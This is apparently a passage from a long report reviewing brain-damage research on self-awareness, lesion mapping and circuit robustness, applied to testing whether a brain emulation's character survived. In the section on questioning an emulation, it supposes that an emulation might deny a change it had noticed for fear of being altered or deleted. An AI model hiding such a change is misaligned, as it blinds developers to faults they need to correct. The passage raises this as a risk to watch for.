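Denial is a psychological defence against distressing knowledge. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Weinstein and Kahn thought that even unawareness of paralysis was such a defence. Relatives told them that, before their illness, the unaware patients had been more inclined to deny problems than the aware ones, though hindsight may have affected the relatives' memories.

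Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, explain how clinicians try to distinguish unawareness from denial after a head injury. An unaware patient usually seems bland or puzzled when a doctor describes his problems. A patient in denial argues, gets angry or tries to end the conversation. In a Dutch study of 78 patients, ratings of unawareness were higher after more severe injuries (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4), but ratings of denial were unrelated to severity. This would be expected if brain damage causes unawareness and fear causes denial. But the correlations are modest, and many patients show both.

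### Patients who described their former selves

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, measured how well patients knew their own personalities. They studied 12 people with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. Each person rated themselves on eight traits using a questionnaire, the Interpersonal Adjectives Scales. A close relative then rated the person both as they were now and as they had been before the illness. For healthy people, the earlier rating was for the time before retirement or five years before.

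The table shows how far the frontotemporal patients' average self-ratings were above or below their relatives' ratings. Ten points is one standard deviation in the general population.

| Trait | Compared with relatives' view of the patient now | Compared with relatives' view of the patient before |
|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
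| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Warm, agreeable | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Assured, dominant | +8.9 | −7.1 |

On six of the eight traits, the patients' self-descriptions were closer to their relatives' ratings of their past personality than to the ratings of their present one. On the other two, arrogance and unpretentiousness, both ratings fitted about equally well. The Alzheimer's patients also described their former selves on four traits, including submissiveness and extraversion, but they described their current selves on coldness and on dominance, the trait on which they had changed most. Healthy people's self-ratings were not closer to the earlier rating on any trait.

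Confused or careless patients would be unlikely to describe their former personalities by chance. But relatives may remember a patient's earlier character too fondly, and patients may flatter themselves, so the two descriptions could agree without either being accurate. Rankin and colleagues also compared group averages, which do not show that each patient described his own former self.

A larger study from the same San Francisco clinic found much the same for empathy. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* (Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) included 28 patients with bvFTD and 16 with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia. Relatives gave the bvFTD patients an average empathy score of 21.0, compared with 28.8 for healthy people. The bvFTD patients rated themselves 5.8 points higher than their relatives did, and the semantic variant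 patients overrated themselves by 7.7 points. On average, the two groups' self-ratings were within 0.3 points of relatives' ratings of what they were like before the illness. But the standard deviation of this difference was 6.1 points, so many patients' self-ratings did not closely match those earlier selves as relatives described them.

### Why the picture goes out of date

One theory, the Cognitive Awareness Model, assumes that the brain stores general knowledge about what a person is like and what they can do. When the person does something, a comparison process checks the result against this knowledge. A mismatch normally makes the person aware that something is different, and the brain updates the stored knowledge.

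*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) describes two ways patients can remain unaware of their own change. In executive anosognosia, self-monitoring fails, so a man might make a cruel remark without registering that it was unlike him. In mnemonic anosognosia, he might notice the remark but not retain what he had learned about himself. In 2009, Mograbi and colleagues called the resulting self-image the "petrified self" because it stays as it was before the illness.

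Memory loss plausibly contributes to this unawareness in Alzheimer's disease. In one experiment that Lenzoni and colleagues review, patients estimated their memory more accurately after taking a memory test, but an hour later their estimates were as poor as before. Lenzoni and colleagues add that the metaphor concerns how people describe themselves, and does not mean that people with dementia cannot change.

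The same explanation works less well for bvFTD. *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* points out that these patients lack insight even though their memory for events is relatively spared. Many of the Sydney patients did have memory problems, which may contribute, but these can hardly be the whole cause.

Sollberger and colleagues suggest another cause. People learn what they are like partly from how others react, so a patient who cannot understand a hurt look misses evidence that he has been unkind. *Deficits in Facial Emotion Recognition Indicate Behavioral Changes and Impaired Self-Awareness*, a study of moderate to severe head injury, provides some support. Patients who were worse at recognising emotions in faces tended to have changed more, according to their relatives, and to be less aware of their limitations. A more severe injury might cause all three problems, so the study does not show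 that misreading faces causes the lack of insight.

### The regions involved

Sollberger and colleagues compared brain scans with errors in people's ratings of their own empathy. Those who overrated it had less grey matter in the front of the temporal lobes, mainly on the right. Part of this area, in the right temporal pole and insula, was also related to empathy itself. Damage there might therefore reduce both a person's concern for others and their ability to notice the loss.

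The main area on their map covered about 116 cubic centimetres. After they adjusted for diagnosis and for how much each person had changed, only one area of less than four cubic centimetres remained, under a more lenient statistical test. These volumes measure the areas where shrinkage was related to self-rating, not how much tissue patients had lost. Patients with these diseases have widespread damage, so the study can't show whether a lesion of that size would be enough to stop someone noticing their own change.

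Other studies implicate other brain regions. Hengstschläger, Sommerlad and Huntley (2022), in *What Are the Neural Correlates of Impaired Awareness of Social Cognition*, found eight imaging studies of people with dementia who were unaware of their social deficits. The regions involved included the frontal pole, orbitofrontal cortex, temporal pole, amygdala and insula. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the four best studies each used a different questionnaire. Only one study compared brain metabolism with awareness of personality traits. Its patients judged their own traits poorly, but their errors were not related to activity in any region.

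Lenzoni and colleagues link Alzheimer's patients' unawareness of their own change to the medial frontal cortex and to weaker connections between it and the hippocampus. This fits the idea that these patients fail to store new information about themselves.

Evidence from small lesions is scarce. *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders* cites one patient who remained unaware of deficits after a stroke in the right anterior cingulate cortex. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies that found damage to several long white matter pathways in patients unaware of their paralysis. If awareness of character also depends on long pathways, scattered connection errors could impair it, but nobody has shown this.

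### Differences between disorders

Unawareness is most severe in bvFTD. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 bvFTD patients and their informants rated how much the patients had changed. The patients reported a median increase in apathy of 1 point, while the informants reported 38. For disinhibition, the figures were 0 and 19. In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, bvFTD patients' ratings of their own apathy did not correlate significantly with their carers' ratings. For healthy people, the correlations were 0.5 to 0.71.

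Alzheimer's disease affects insight less consistently than frontotemporal dementia does. *Insight deficits (anosognosia) in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer’s disease* (Caixeta and Nitrini, 2009) found serious loss of insight in all 20 frontotemporal patients, but milder and more variable loss in 22 Alzheimer's patients. Researchers who rely on patients' own ratings can still miss personality changes that the patients haven't noticed. *Meta-Analysis of Personality Traits in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that informants rated patients as less agreeable and less conscientious than healthy people, while the patients' own ratings showed no significant difference.

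Most patients have at least some awareness of their difficulties after a head injury. Prigatano and Sherer estimate that 20 to 25 percent of those with moderate to severe injuries have clinically significant unawareness. This figure comes mainly from questionnaires about everyday competence, including the control of emotions, so the rate for changes in character alone could differ. In *Family member reported symptom burden, predictors of caregiver burden and treatment effects*, patients and relatives gave nearly identical average ratings of the patients' competence (117.9 and 118.9). But when asked for the main problems, relatives named more emotional and social ones, while patients named more cognitive and physical ones. Patients may therefore know that they are impaired without recognising the changes that trouble their families.

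Some patients notice more than their relatives do. In *Psychological Outcome in Young Survivors of Severe TBI*, young people reported more psychological problems than their relatives did. The two groups agreed well about visible behaviour but less well about problems that others cannot easily see. People with mild head injuries in *Specificity of Cognitive and Behavioral Complaints in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* also complained of changes that their relatives did not confirm. A few of the studies that Burns and colleagues reviewed describe patients who felt they had lost their sense of self, or that their past and present selves no longer connected.

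### How far to trust relatives

Most of these studies treat the relative's rating as the truth and any difference as the patient's error. If an exhausted wife exaggerates her husband's coldness, he will seem to lack insight even if his own rating is accurate. Relatives can also understate a change, out of loyalty or because they have grown used to it.

Healthy people also rate themselves differently from how their relatives rate them. Across Rankin's eight traits, the average difference was 8.6 points for healthy people, about 12 for the Alzheimer's patients and 18 for the frontotemporal patients. So ordinary disagreement might account for nearly half the discrepancy in the frontotemporal group.

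In *Self versus Family Ratings of the Frontal Systems Behaviour Scale*, a study of adults who had injured their heads as children, patients' ratings correlated with their scores on tests of frontal function, but relatives' ratings did not. *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia* reports a similar pattern for everyday tasks. Over two years, patients' ratings of their own abilities fell at about the same rate as their test scores, while carers' ratings fell faster. Carers may have overestimated the decline, or everyday ability may have declined faster than cognition. Neither study measured kindness or honesty, which other people may be better able to judge.

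Relatives may also disagree with one another, since a daughter who visits on Sundays and a wife who lives with the patient see different behaviour. Rankin and colleagues cite research in which close relatives of people with dementia agreed very well, but the pairs of informants who tested an early version of the Iowa scales agreed only moderately.

Dating a change is even harder. The family in *Behind closed doors* decided only in retrospect that the father's bvFTD had probably started about eight years before the diagnosis. Still, according to *Functional Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, informant ratings are widely regarded as the most valid way to assess personality in dementia, despite their biases. To judge an emulation, several informants who had rated the original before the scan would be much better than one who had to rely on memory.

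### Asking an emulation whether it has changed

A scan that preserved a person's memories would probably also preserve his self-image. If developers gave the emulation a personality questionnaire straight after the upload, it could repeat the original's answers almost exactly, even if a fault had already made it callous. It would resemble Rankin's frontotemporal patients in this respect. The matching answers would show that the self-image had survived, but would be little evidence of how the emulation would behave.

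Unlike a sound emulation, one with fixed synapses could not correct its self-image as it gained experience. Like the Alzheimer's patients after their memory test, it might recognise, while still thinking about an incident, that it had been cruel, but later describe itself as kind.

The value of a sincere report depends on how many faulty emulations would notice their fault. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 emulations have a serious fault of character, and that 95 percent of the sound ones say they feel unchanged. If only a quarter of the faulty ones are unaware of their fault, as after head injury, then about 13 of the 915 that say they feel unchanged are faulty. That is 1.4 percent, compared with 5 percent of all the emulations, so asking is useful. If 95 percent of the faulty ones are unaware, which is closer to bvFTD, then 5 percent of those that say they feel unchanged are faulty, and their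 answers provide no information.

An emulation might also have reason to deny a change it had noticed, particularly if it feared that developers would alter or delete it. A report that something feels wrong therefore deserves serious attention, though even a perfect emulation might find its new circumstances strange.

Developers could learn more by showing the emulation a disguised transcript of one of its own conversations and asking it to judge the speaker. *Functional Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that Alzheimer's patients who lack insight can still judge other people. If the emulation called the speaker cruel but described itself as gentle, its self-image would probably be out of date. An emulation with a fault like bvFTD might see nothing wrong with the speaker either, so developers would also need people who knew the original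 to read the transcript.

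## Why some damage changes character and other damage does not

A stroke 15 millimetres across can take away a person's initiative, yet some people live fairly ordinary lives with only one working cerebral hemisphere. An injury's effect on character depends on its size, but also on how quickly the damage occurred, how old the person was, and how the damaged tissue was connected to the rest of the brain.

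### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain when nothing else controls the child's epilepsy. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had this operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. Regions that normally work together were about as closely coordinated as in healthy people. The main difference was stronger coordination between networks.

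Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same difference in a middle-aged man who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected as an adult, after a massive stroke. Six years later he was functioning well, and all seven networks in his remaining hemisphere were more closely coordinated with each other than in 20 healthy people. Even an adult brain can evidently adapt to losing the use of a hemisphere.

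None of this shows that character survived. "Functioning well" describes a person's abilities, which can be good even if their character has changed a great deal. Kliemann's six adults had no adult character before the operation to compare with the later one. Their diseased hemisphere had probably also lost some of its functions to the other one before surgeons removed it. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral*, note that social understanding and emotion normally involve regions in both hemispheres. A child who grows up with one hemisphere may well develop a good character, but not necessarily the one the same child would have developed with two.

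### Spare capacity, reorganisation and speed

Brains tolerate damage partly through redundancy, where several components do the same job. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with its own independent noise. The noise in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so losing ten of them raises it by only about 5 percent. Redundancy protects a brain immediately, but only where it has many similar cells. A rare type such as the von Economo neuron may have few substitutes.

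Compensation, by contrast, follows the damage. A lesion can silence distant healthy regions by depriving them of their usual input, which neurologists call diaschisis. These regions may recover as their synapses adjust. The review *Whole-Brain Network Models* describes a simulation in which changes in the strength of inhibitory synapses restored neurons' firing rates after simulated damage. But normal firing rates do not guarantee normal character, since a neuron can fire at its usual rate in response to the wrong inputs.

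Slow damage often does less harm than fast damage because compensation takes time. Low-grade gliomas, tumours that grow among the brain's own cells, typically widen by about four millimetres a year. Many patients have no obvious deficit until a first seizure, whereas a stroke of the same size in the same place might leave them unable to speak. In 2007, Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau argued that slow growth gives the brain time to reorganise. Meningiomas push tissue aside before they destroy it, and the displaced tissue may keep working.

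However, a routine examination of speech and movement can easily miss a loss of tact. EVR's meningioma also grew slowly, and his personality changed before anyone found the tumor.

Being young when the brain is damaged helps people recover some abilities more than others. Children who lose the left hemisphere often regain speech, which adults seldom do as fully. Judging by Anderson's two patients, who were injured in infancy, moral reasoning may be an exception, because a young brain can reorganise more but also has more left to learn.

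An emulation with fixed synapses would have redundancy but could do little to compensate for its errors. Those errors would all be present from the start, so the emulation would resemble a stroke patient more than someone with a slow-growing tumour.

### Measuring hubs

A hub is a brain region with unusually many or unusually important connections to other regions. Researchers look for hubs in structural maps, which show the fibres between regions, and in functional maps, which show the regions that tend to be active at the same time.

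The simplest measure is degree, the number of connections a region has. Another, betweenness centrality, counts how many of the shortest paths between other regions run through it. A third, the participation coefficient, measures how evenly a region's connections are spread over the network's modules, which are groups of closely connected regions. If region $i$ has $k_i$ connections, of which $k_{im}$ go to module $m$, its participation coefficient is

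$$P_i = 1-\sum_m\left(\frac{k_{im}}{k_i}\right)^2.$$

A region with 12 connections scores 0 if they all lie in one module. If it has four in each of three modules, it scores 0.67, and researchers call it a connector hub.

The choice of measure matters because a region in a large module can have a high degree just by being active at the same time as its many neighbours. Losing that region might disturb its own module but leave the others largely intact.

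### Random loss and the loss of hubs

In scale-free networks, most nodes have few connections and a handful, called hubs, have very many. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed that these networks survive random failures very well but collapse when they lose their hubs.

For example, suppose a network has 100 nodes, four of them hubs. The hubs are all connected to one another, and each is also connected to 24 ordinary nodes that have no other connections. If four nodes fail at random, there is an 85 percent chance that all the hubs survive and the 96 remaining nodes stay connected. If the four hubs fail instead, no two of the 96 remaining nodes are connected.

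Real networks also withstand random losses better than the loss of their best-connected nodes. According to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, the Internet would break apart if it lost about 3 percent of its nodes, starting with the best connected. For a sample of the World Wide Web, the figure was 6.7 percent. Food webs could lose an estimated 95 percent of their species at random before fragmenting, but only about 20 percent if the best-connected species went first.

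The brain is probably less fragile than a scale-free network when it loses hubs. In 2006, Sophie Achard and colleagues found that a functional map of the human brain tolerated the loss of its hubs better than a comparable scale-free network did, and tolerated random loss about equally well. But a person's character could change long before the network broke into pieces, so a high tolerance for random loss is only limited reassurance about missing connections in an emulation.

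### Simulated lesions

In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated how damage affects activity in a human brain network. Their model combined a map of the fibres between 998 patches of cortex, each about 1.5 square centimetres, with equations that generated spontaneous activity in every patch. They deleted patches and measured how coordination changed among the rest. They chose the patches at random, in order of importance, or as a group of neighbours, which resembles the damage from a stroke.

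Lesions along the midline of the cortex and near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes had large effects, often in both hemispheres, while lesions in areas that handle basic sensation and movement had more local effects. The midline includes the anterior cingulate cortex and much of the vmPFC, so the result fits the clinical evidence on character. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* describes an earlier model of the macaque brain, by Honey and Sporns, in which lesions to hubs also caused larger changes that spread beyond the damaged area.

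These models predict changes in coordination, not behaviour. They are also too coarse to show what scattered missing synapses would do, because they delete whole patches of cortex. At 16 million neurons per cubic centimetre and a cortical thickness of 2.5 millimetres, one patch would contain about six million neurons.

Deleting a patch also omits some effects of a real injury. When Van Horn and colleagues adapted the method for Phineas Gage, they also removed fibres that passed through the damaged area. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* compared patients' brain networks with healthy networks from which the researchers had deleted regions. The two differed in several ways, which suggests that real brains reorganise after losing a region. This reorganisation may restore a function or be an unwanted effect of the lesion.

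### Patients with damaged hubs

In 2014, David Warren and colleagues studied 30 people with local brain damage to test whether the effects of a lesion depend on whether it hits a hub. In 19 of them, the lesion was at one of six connector hubs, where several networks meet. In the other 11, it was at one of two places with a high degree, meaning many connections. Damage to connector hubs caused severe problems across many cognitive abilities, while damage to the high-degree places caused narrower problems.

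High-degree regions often belong to the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves and others and includes much of the vmPFC. EVR, whose brain damage ruined his life but spared his test scores, might have had an extreme form of a narrow deficit. Warren's result raises the possibility that the hubs most important for intelligence are not the ones most important for character, but it doesn't establish this.

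Justin Reber and colleagues (2021) studied much larger groups, of 402 and 102 patients. They compared damage to functional hubs, which are areas of grey matter with a high participation coefficient, with damage to white matter that many structural connections pass through. Damage to this dense white matter was consistently related to cognitive impairment. The relationship was weaker and less consistent for damage to the functional hubs and to hubs defined by six other grey matter measures.

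Two other studies support a link between hubs and cognition. In *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, lesions in parts of the thalamus with stronger hub properties were associated with wider problems in planning, language and memory. *The relationship between radiotherapy dose and cognitive outcomes* found that higher radiation doses to nine places on the left side of the brain were linked to worse cognition, and that such links were more common at hubs.

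One proposed explanation is a cascade in which activity that can no longer take its usual route may shift to the hubs, overload them and then move to other hubs, according to *Presurgical structural connectivity predicts postsurgical cognitive impairment in glioma patients*. This remains a hypothesis, and some of the patient evidence is weak. *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence* criticises a study of 75 stroke patients for recruiting only people with cognitive impairment, which meant it could not show how many people had damaged hubs but no impairment.

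Nearly all these studies measured cognition. Nobody has shown in a comparably large group that damage to hubs predicts relatives' ratings of character. Hubs shrink early in bvFTD, which suggests a link, but the disease damages much else too. If hub damage usually impairs many abilities at once, patients in whom only character changes may have damage outside the hubs.

### Crimes after brain lesions

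In 2018, Ryan Darby and colleagues collected 17 published cases in which a person with no criminal history started breaking the law after a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, including the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and both temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in every case. Darby's team used lesion network mapping to see whether the lesions had something in common other than location.

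To apply the method, researchers first mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then use resting scans of about 1,000 healthy people to map the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. Finally, they combine the maps from all the patients to find regions connected to most of the lesions. The patients don't need resting scans, so researchers can use old case reports, but they must assume that the patients' brains were wired much like the average healthy brain.

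Darby and colleagues found that all 17 lesions were connected to a single network. It included regions involved in moral judgment, valuing outcomes and understanding other minds, but not those most involved in empathy or mental control. The same pattern of connections appeared in 23 further cases in which the crimes had probably begun after the lesion. Lesions causing four other disorders had a different pattern.

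If this is right, damage in different parts of the brain can lead to similar misconduct by disturbing the same network. But Darby chose the patients because they had broken the law, so the study has the same selection bias as other collections of case reports.

### The dispute over lesion network mapping

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method produces much the same map for almost any symptom. They noticed that published maps for conditions as different as addiction, migraine and schizophrenia closely resembled one another, and traced the resemblance to simple arithmetic. In essence, the value that the method gives region $r$ is

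$$L_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} C_{i_s r},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $i_s$ is the region damaged in patient $s$, and $C_{ir}$ is the correlation between the activity of regions $i$ and $r$ in healthy people. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, this becomes the average of region $r$'s correlations with the whole brain. In other words, it measures how well connected $r$ is, whatever the patients' symptoms.

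Suppose a hub has a correlation of 0.6 with each of ten other regions, and those ten have correlations of only 0.1 with one another. If five patients each have a lesion in a different one of the ten, the hub's average correlation with the damaged regions will be 0.6, whichever five they are. The average will be 0.28 for the damaged regions themselves, counting each one's perfect correlation with itself, and 0.1 for the undamaged ones. The hub will therefore stand out regardless of which symptom or behavior the patients share.

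Van den Heuvel and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they re-analysed 102 published maps. Of these, 78 significantly resembled a plain map of how connected each region is. For several conditions, moving the lesions to random places produced maps very similar to the originals (correlations of 0.73 to 0.95). Where lesion data were available, nine general features of the healthy connectivity data explained an average of 93 percent of the variation in the maps. Lesions that cluster in one area produce a more distinctive map, but it mainly reflects the network that area belongs to.

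According to van den Heuvel and colleagues, the variant that adds patients' symptom scores has a similar weakness. Their critique undercuts the evidence from the maps of spirituality and fundamentalism, including the close match between the two fundamentalism samples. It also means that a map full of hubs is not evidence that hubs cause a symptom, because the method tends to highlight hubs anyway.

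Defenders say the critics left out an essential step. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, compare each map with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms. This should remove whatever all the maps share. Their own reanalysis, posted as a preprint, supported the method. Van den Heuvel replied that no extra test can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same connectivity data from healthy people. František Váša, a neuroscientist in neither group, told Askham that the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

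The critics' own figures don't rule this out. The correlations between the 102 maps had an average absolute size of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so two maps shared only about a fifth of their variation on average. That is a lot of overlap for unrelated conditions, but the maps still differed.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, a preprint that has not passed peer review. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' size, shape and overlap, and kept only regions that stood out more in the real map than in the random ones. The visual cortex passed this test in the map for 40 patients with visual problems, as did the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex in the map for 43 patients with amnesia. No region passed for migraine, but that map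 was based on only 11 places where grey matter had shrunk, so the test may have had too little data to detect anything.

This is good evidence that lesion maps can contain real information about some symptoms, but Cui and colleagues did not test criminal behaviour. Darby's comparison with four other disorders is the sort of check Siddiqi and Fox recommend. But Van den Heuvel and colleagues think such checks largely repeat the original test, and Cui and colleagues think comparing a symptom with a mixture of unrelated ones is too crude.

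Later studies of misconduct don't settle the matter. *The origins of evil* remapped Darby's 17 lesions using regions that are active together during tasks instead of at rest. The maps for individual lesions overlapped by at most 29.4 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared network. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* found two distinct patterns among aggressive patients. Of the 30 patients who had also broken the law, 25 had lesions in a cluster centred on the vmPFC, and that cluster's map closely resembled the published one for criminal behaviour. However, two sets of lesions in the same area would produce similar maps even if the critics are right.

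The link between the vmPFC and misconduct does not depend on this dispute, because direct comparisons of patients also support it. It is still uncertain whether lesions elsewhere change conduct through the same network.

### Cutting the connection

In 2025, Isaiah Kletenik, Christopher Filley and colleagues looked at which bundles of white matter such lesions cut. New criminal behaviour was most strongly associated with damage to the right uncinate fasciculus. The tamping iron probably cut the left one in Gage's brain. The association is anatomically plausible because, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, the bundle connects temporal regions involved in memory and emotion with frontal regions involved in restraint, mood and reward. A lesion in a narrow bundle could therefore separate two large regions without destroying either.

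This approach avoids the main problem with lesion network mapping because it does not rely on resting activity. But it still uses an average healthy brain to locate the fibres, and criminal cases are a highly selected sample. Surgeons who remove the front of a temporal lobe to treat epilepsy usually cut much of the uncinate fasciculus on that side, and most of their patients do not become criminals.

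## Perturbing small circuits, simulated brains and trained networks

Even a small lesion destroys many cells. An error in an emulation could be much smaller, such as one wrong threshold or one missing synapse. Neuroscientists have made changes this small in living animals and computer models, but they measured simple decisions, rhythms and reflexes rather than personality.

### One neuron in a rat

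In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond to a weak current in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They then made a single neuron there fire a short burst of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, and on average the burst produced a response in 5 percent of trials. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) report in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* that the burst consisted of about 14 spikes.

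Stimulating single excitatory cells had weak effects on detection, while stimulating inhibitory cells had stronger but more variable effects. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, concluded that the brain gives extra weight to inhibitory cells and to deep cells that respond strongly to touch. The pattern of firing matters too. Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, describe experiments in which an irregular current worked much better than a steady one, while the length of the stimulation made no difference.

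A single neuron can therefore influence a decision. But it did so in only one trial in twenty, in animals that had learned to detect such signals, and the effect was a momentary response rather than a lasting change in disposition.

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) used light to activate chosen neurons in the barrel cortex of mice. The mice began to notice the stimulation when it activated about 14 neurons, and their performance stopped improving at about 37. Training lowered the threshold, so part of this sensitivity came from practice.

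### Why an extra spike need not matter

London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* that one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's barrel cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those spikes caused another 28, and so on, the third step would produce about 22,000 extra spikes.

Inhibition prevents such runaway growth. In Dalgleish's mice, the more neurons the experimenters activated, the more the surrounding ones fell silent. Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated single neurons in two anaesthetised rats while recording 630 nearby units, most of them probably single cells. Only 50 units changed their firing rate significantly, compared with about 32 expected by chance, and the average rate fell slightly.

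The exact timing of most spikes may also matter little to other neurons. London and colleagues reasoned that a brain this sensitive must be very noisy, so the cortex probably conveys information mainly through firing rates. This may not hold everywhere. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that some neurons in the barrel cortex of active mice fired within milliseconds of a touch, with very little variation. An emulation with wrong signal delays might do badly at tasks that depend on such precision.

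An extra spike also differs from a wrong parameter because the spike changes the brain's state once, $x(t)$ in Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, while a wrong threshold changes the rule $f$ that produces every later state. Similarly, a small disturbance today can change next month's weather without affecting the climate, but a slightly brighter sun would change the climate. Character is more like climate, so the spike experiments provide little evidence about the effects of permanently wrong parameters.

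### Different parameters, the same rhythm

The pyloric circuit provides better evidence on wrong settings. This small group of neurons controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, and its neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a three-cell version of the circuit with more than 20 million combinations of parameters, including the strengths of the synapses and of the ion channels that make each cell fire. About 450,000 combinations produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different values from one another.

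More recent models also show that circuits with very different parameters can behave similarly. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes one set in which all the circuits fired in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

This suggests that an emulation may not need the original's exact values. But only about 2 percent of Prinz's parameter combinations worked. The circuit tolerates a wide range for each parameter only if the others compensate, so a modeller who gets each value roughly right on its own may still get the combination wrong.

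*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that models of the crab circuit tolerate changes in synapses better than changes in the cells' ion channels. If human circuits are similar, this is unfortunate for emulation, because a scan shows synapses far better than it shows the cells' electrical properties.

Two circuits with the same rhythm can also respond differently to stress. Suppose the rhythm depends on excitation minus inhibition. Circuit A has 3 units of excitation and 2 of inhibition, and circuit B has 10 and 9, so the difference is 1 in both. If heat increases excitation by 10 percent and inhibition by 20 percent, the difference falls to 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, which nobody could have predicted from the rhythm at the original temperature.

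Living circuits behave in a similar way. Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues (2012) removed the circuit from crabs and warmed it. Between 7 and 23°C, the neurons kept almost the same relative timing. Above 23°C, the timing varied more between animals, and at extreme temperatures the rhythms broke down but recovered after cooling. Other disturbances can also expose hidden differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) notes that injecting current into a rhythmic circuit can reveal how strongly its neurons are connected.

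An emulation would not overheat in this sense, but it might face exhaustion, fear or rage. It could match recordings of the original at rest very well and still turn violent when provoked. Developers could reduce this risk by recording the original under several kinds of strain before the scan.

### The same wiring, opposite responses

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) examined how far a wiring map determines what neurons do in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The map supplied the wiring, leaving 734 unknown parameters, such as each cell type's resting voltage and response speed. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to estimate movement in video clips, without recordings of neural activity.

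Experiments had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light or to dark. The ten best models together predicted all 32 correctly, and the best single model predicted 30.

But the 50 models did not all work the same way. In living flies, cells called T4c cells respond to upward motion. In some models these cells did the same, in some they responded to downward motion, and in others they had no preferred direction. The average error on the video task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed group, a difference of less than half a percent. A developer who looked only at performance could easily have accepted a reversed model.

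Reversed cells did little harm here because each copy had its own decoder, a separate network trained to interpret that copy's signals. In a whole fly, other neurons would respond to T4c activity as a signal of upward motion, so the same error might send the animal the wrong way.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the problem more generally, using pairs of artificial networks in which a "teacher" stood for a real brain and a "student" for a model of it. Both had the same synaptic weights, but the student started with different cell properties and had to learn to match the teacher. Even when the student performed the teacher's task, its internal activity often differed from the teacher's. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons were enough to correct this. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*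 (2026) also describes a wiring map alone as often insufficient.

The fly model shows how much a few recordings can help. Whether the T4c cells preferred upward or downward motion depended on two other cell types, which had swapped their preferences for light and dark in the reversed models. Measuring the T4c cells' preferred direction in a living fly would therefore show which preferences are correct for all three cell types.

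Sparse wiring also helps, because it leaves fewer connection strengths to guess. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to predict their activity from the wiring alone. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when four fifths did. Adding estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Signals in these simple networks travel in one direction, so the figures may not apply to the human cortex, where many connections form loops.

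### Wrong settings in a simulated fly

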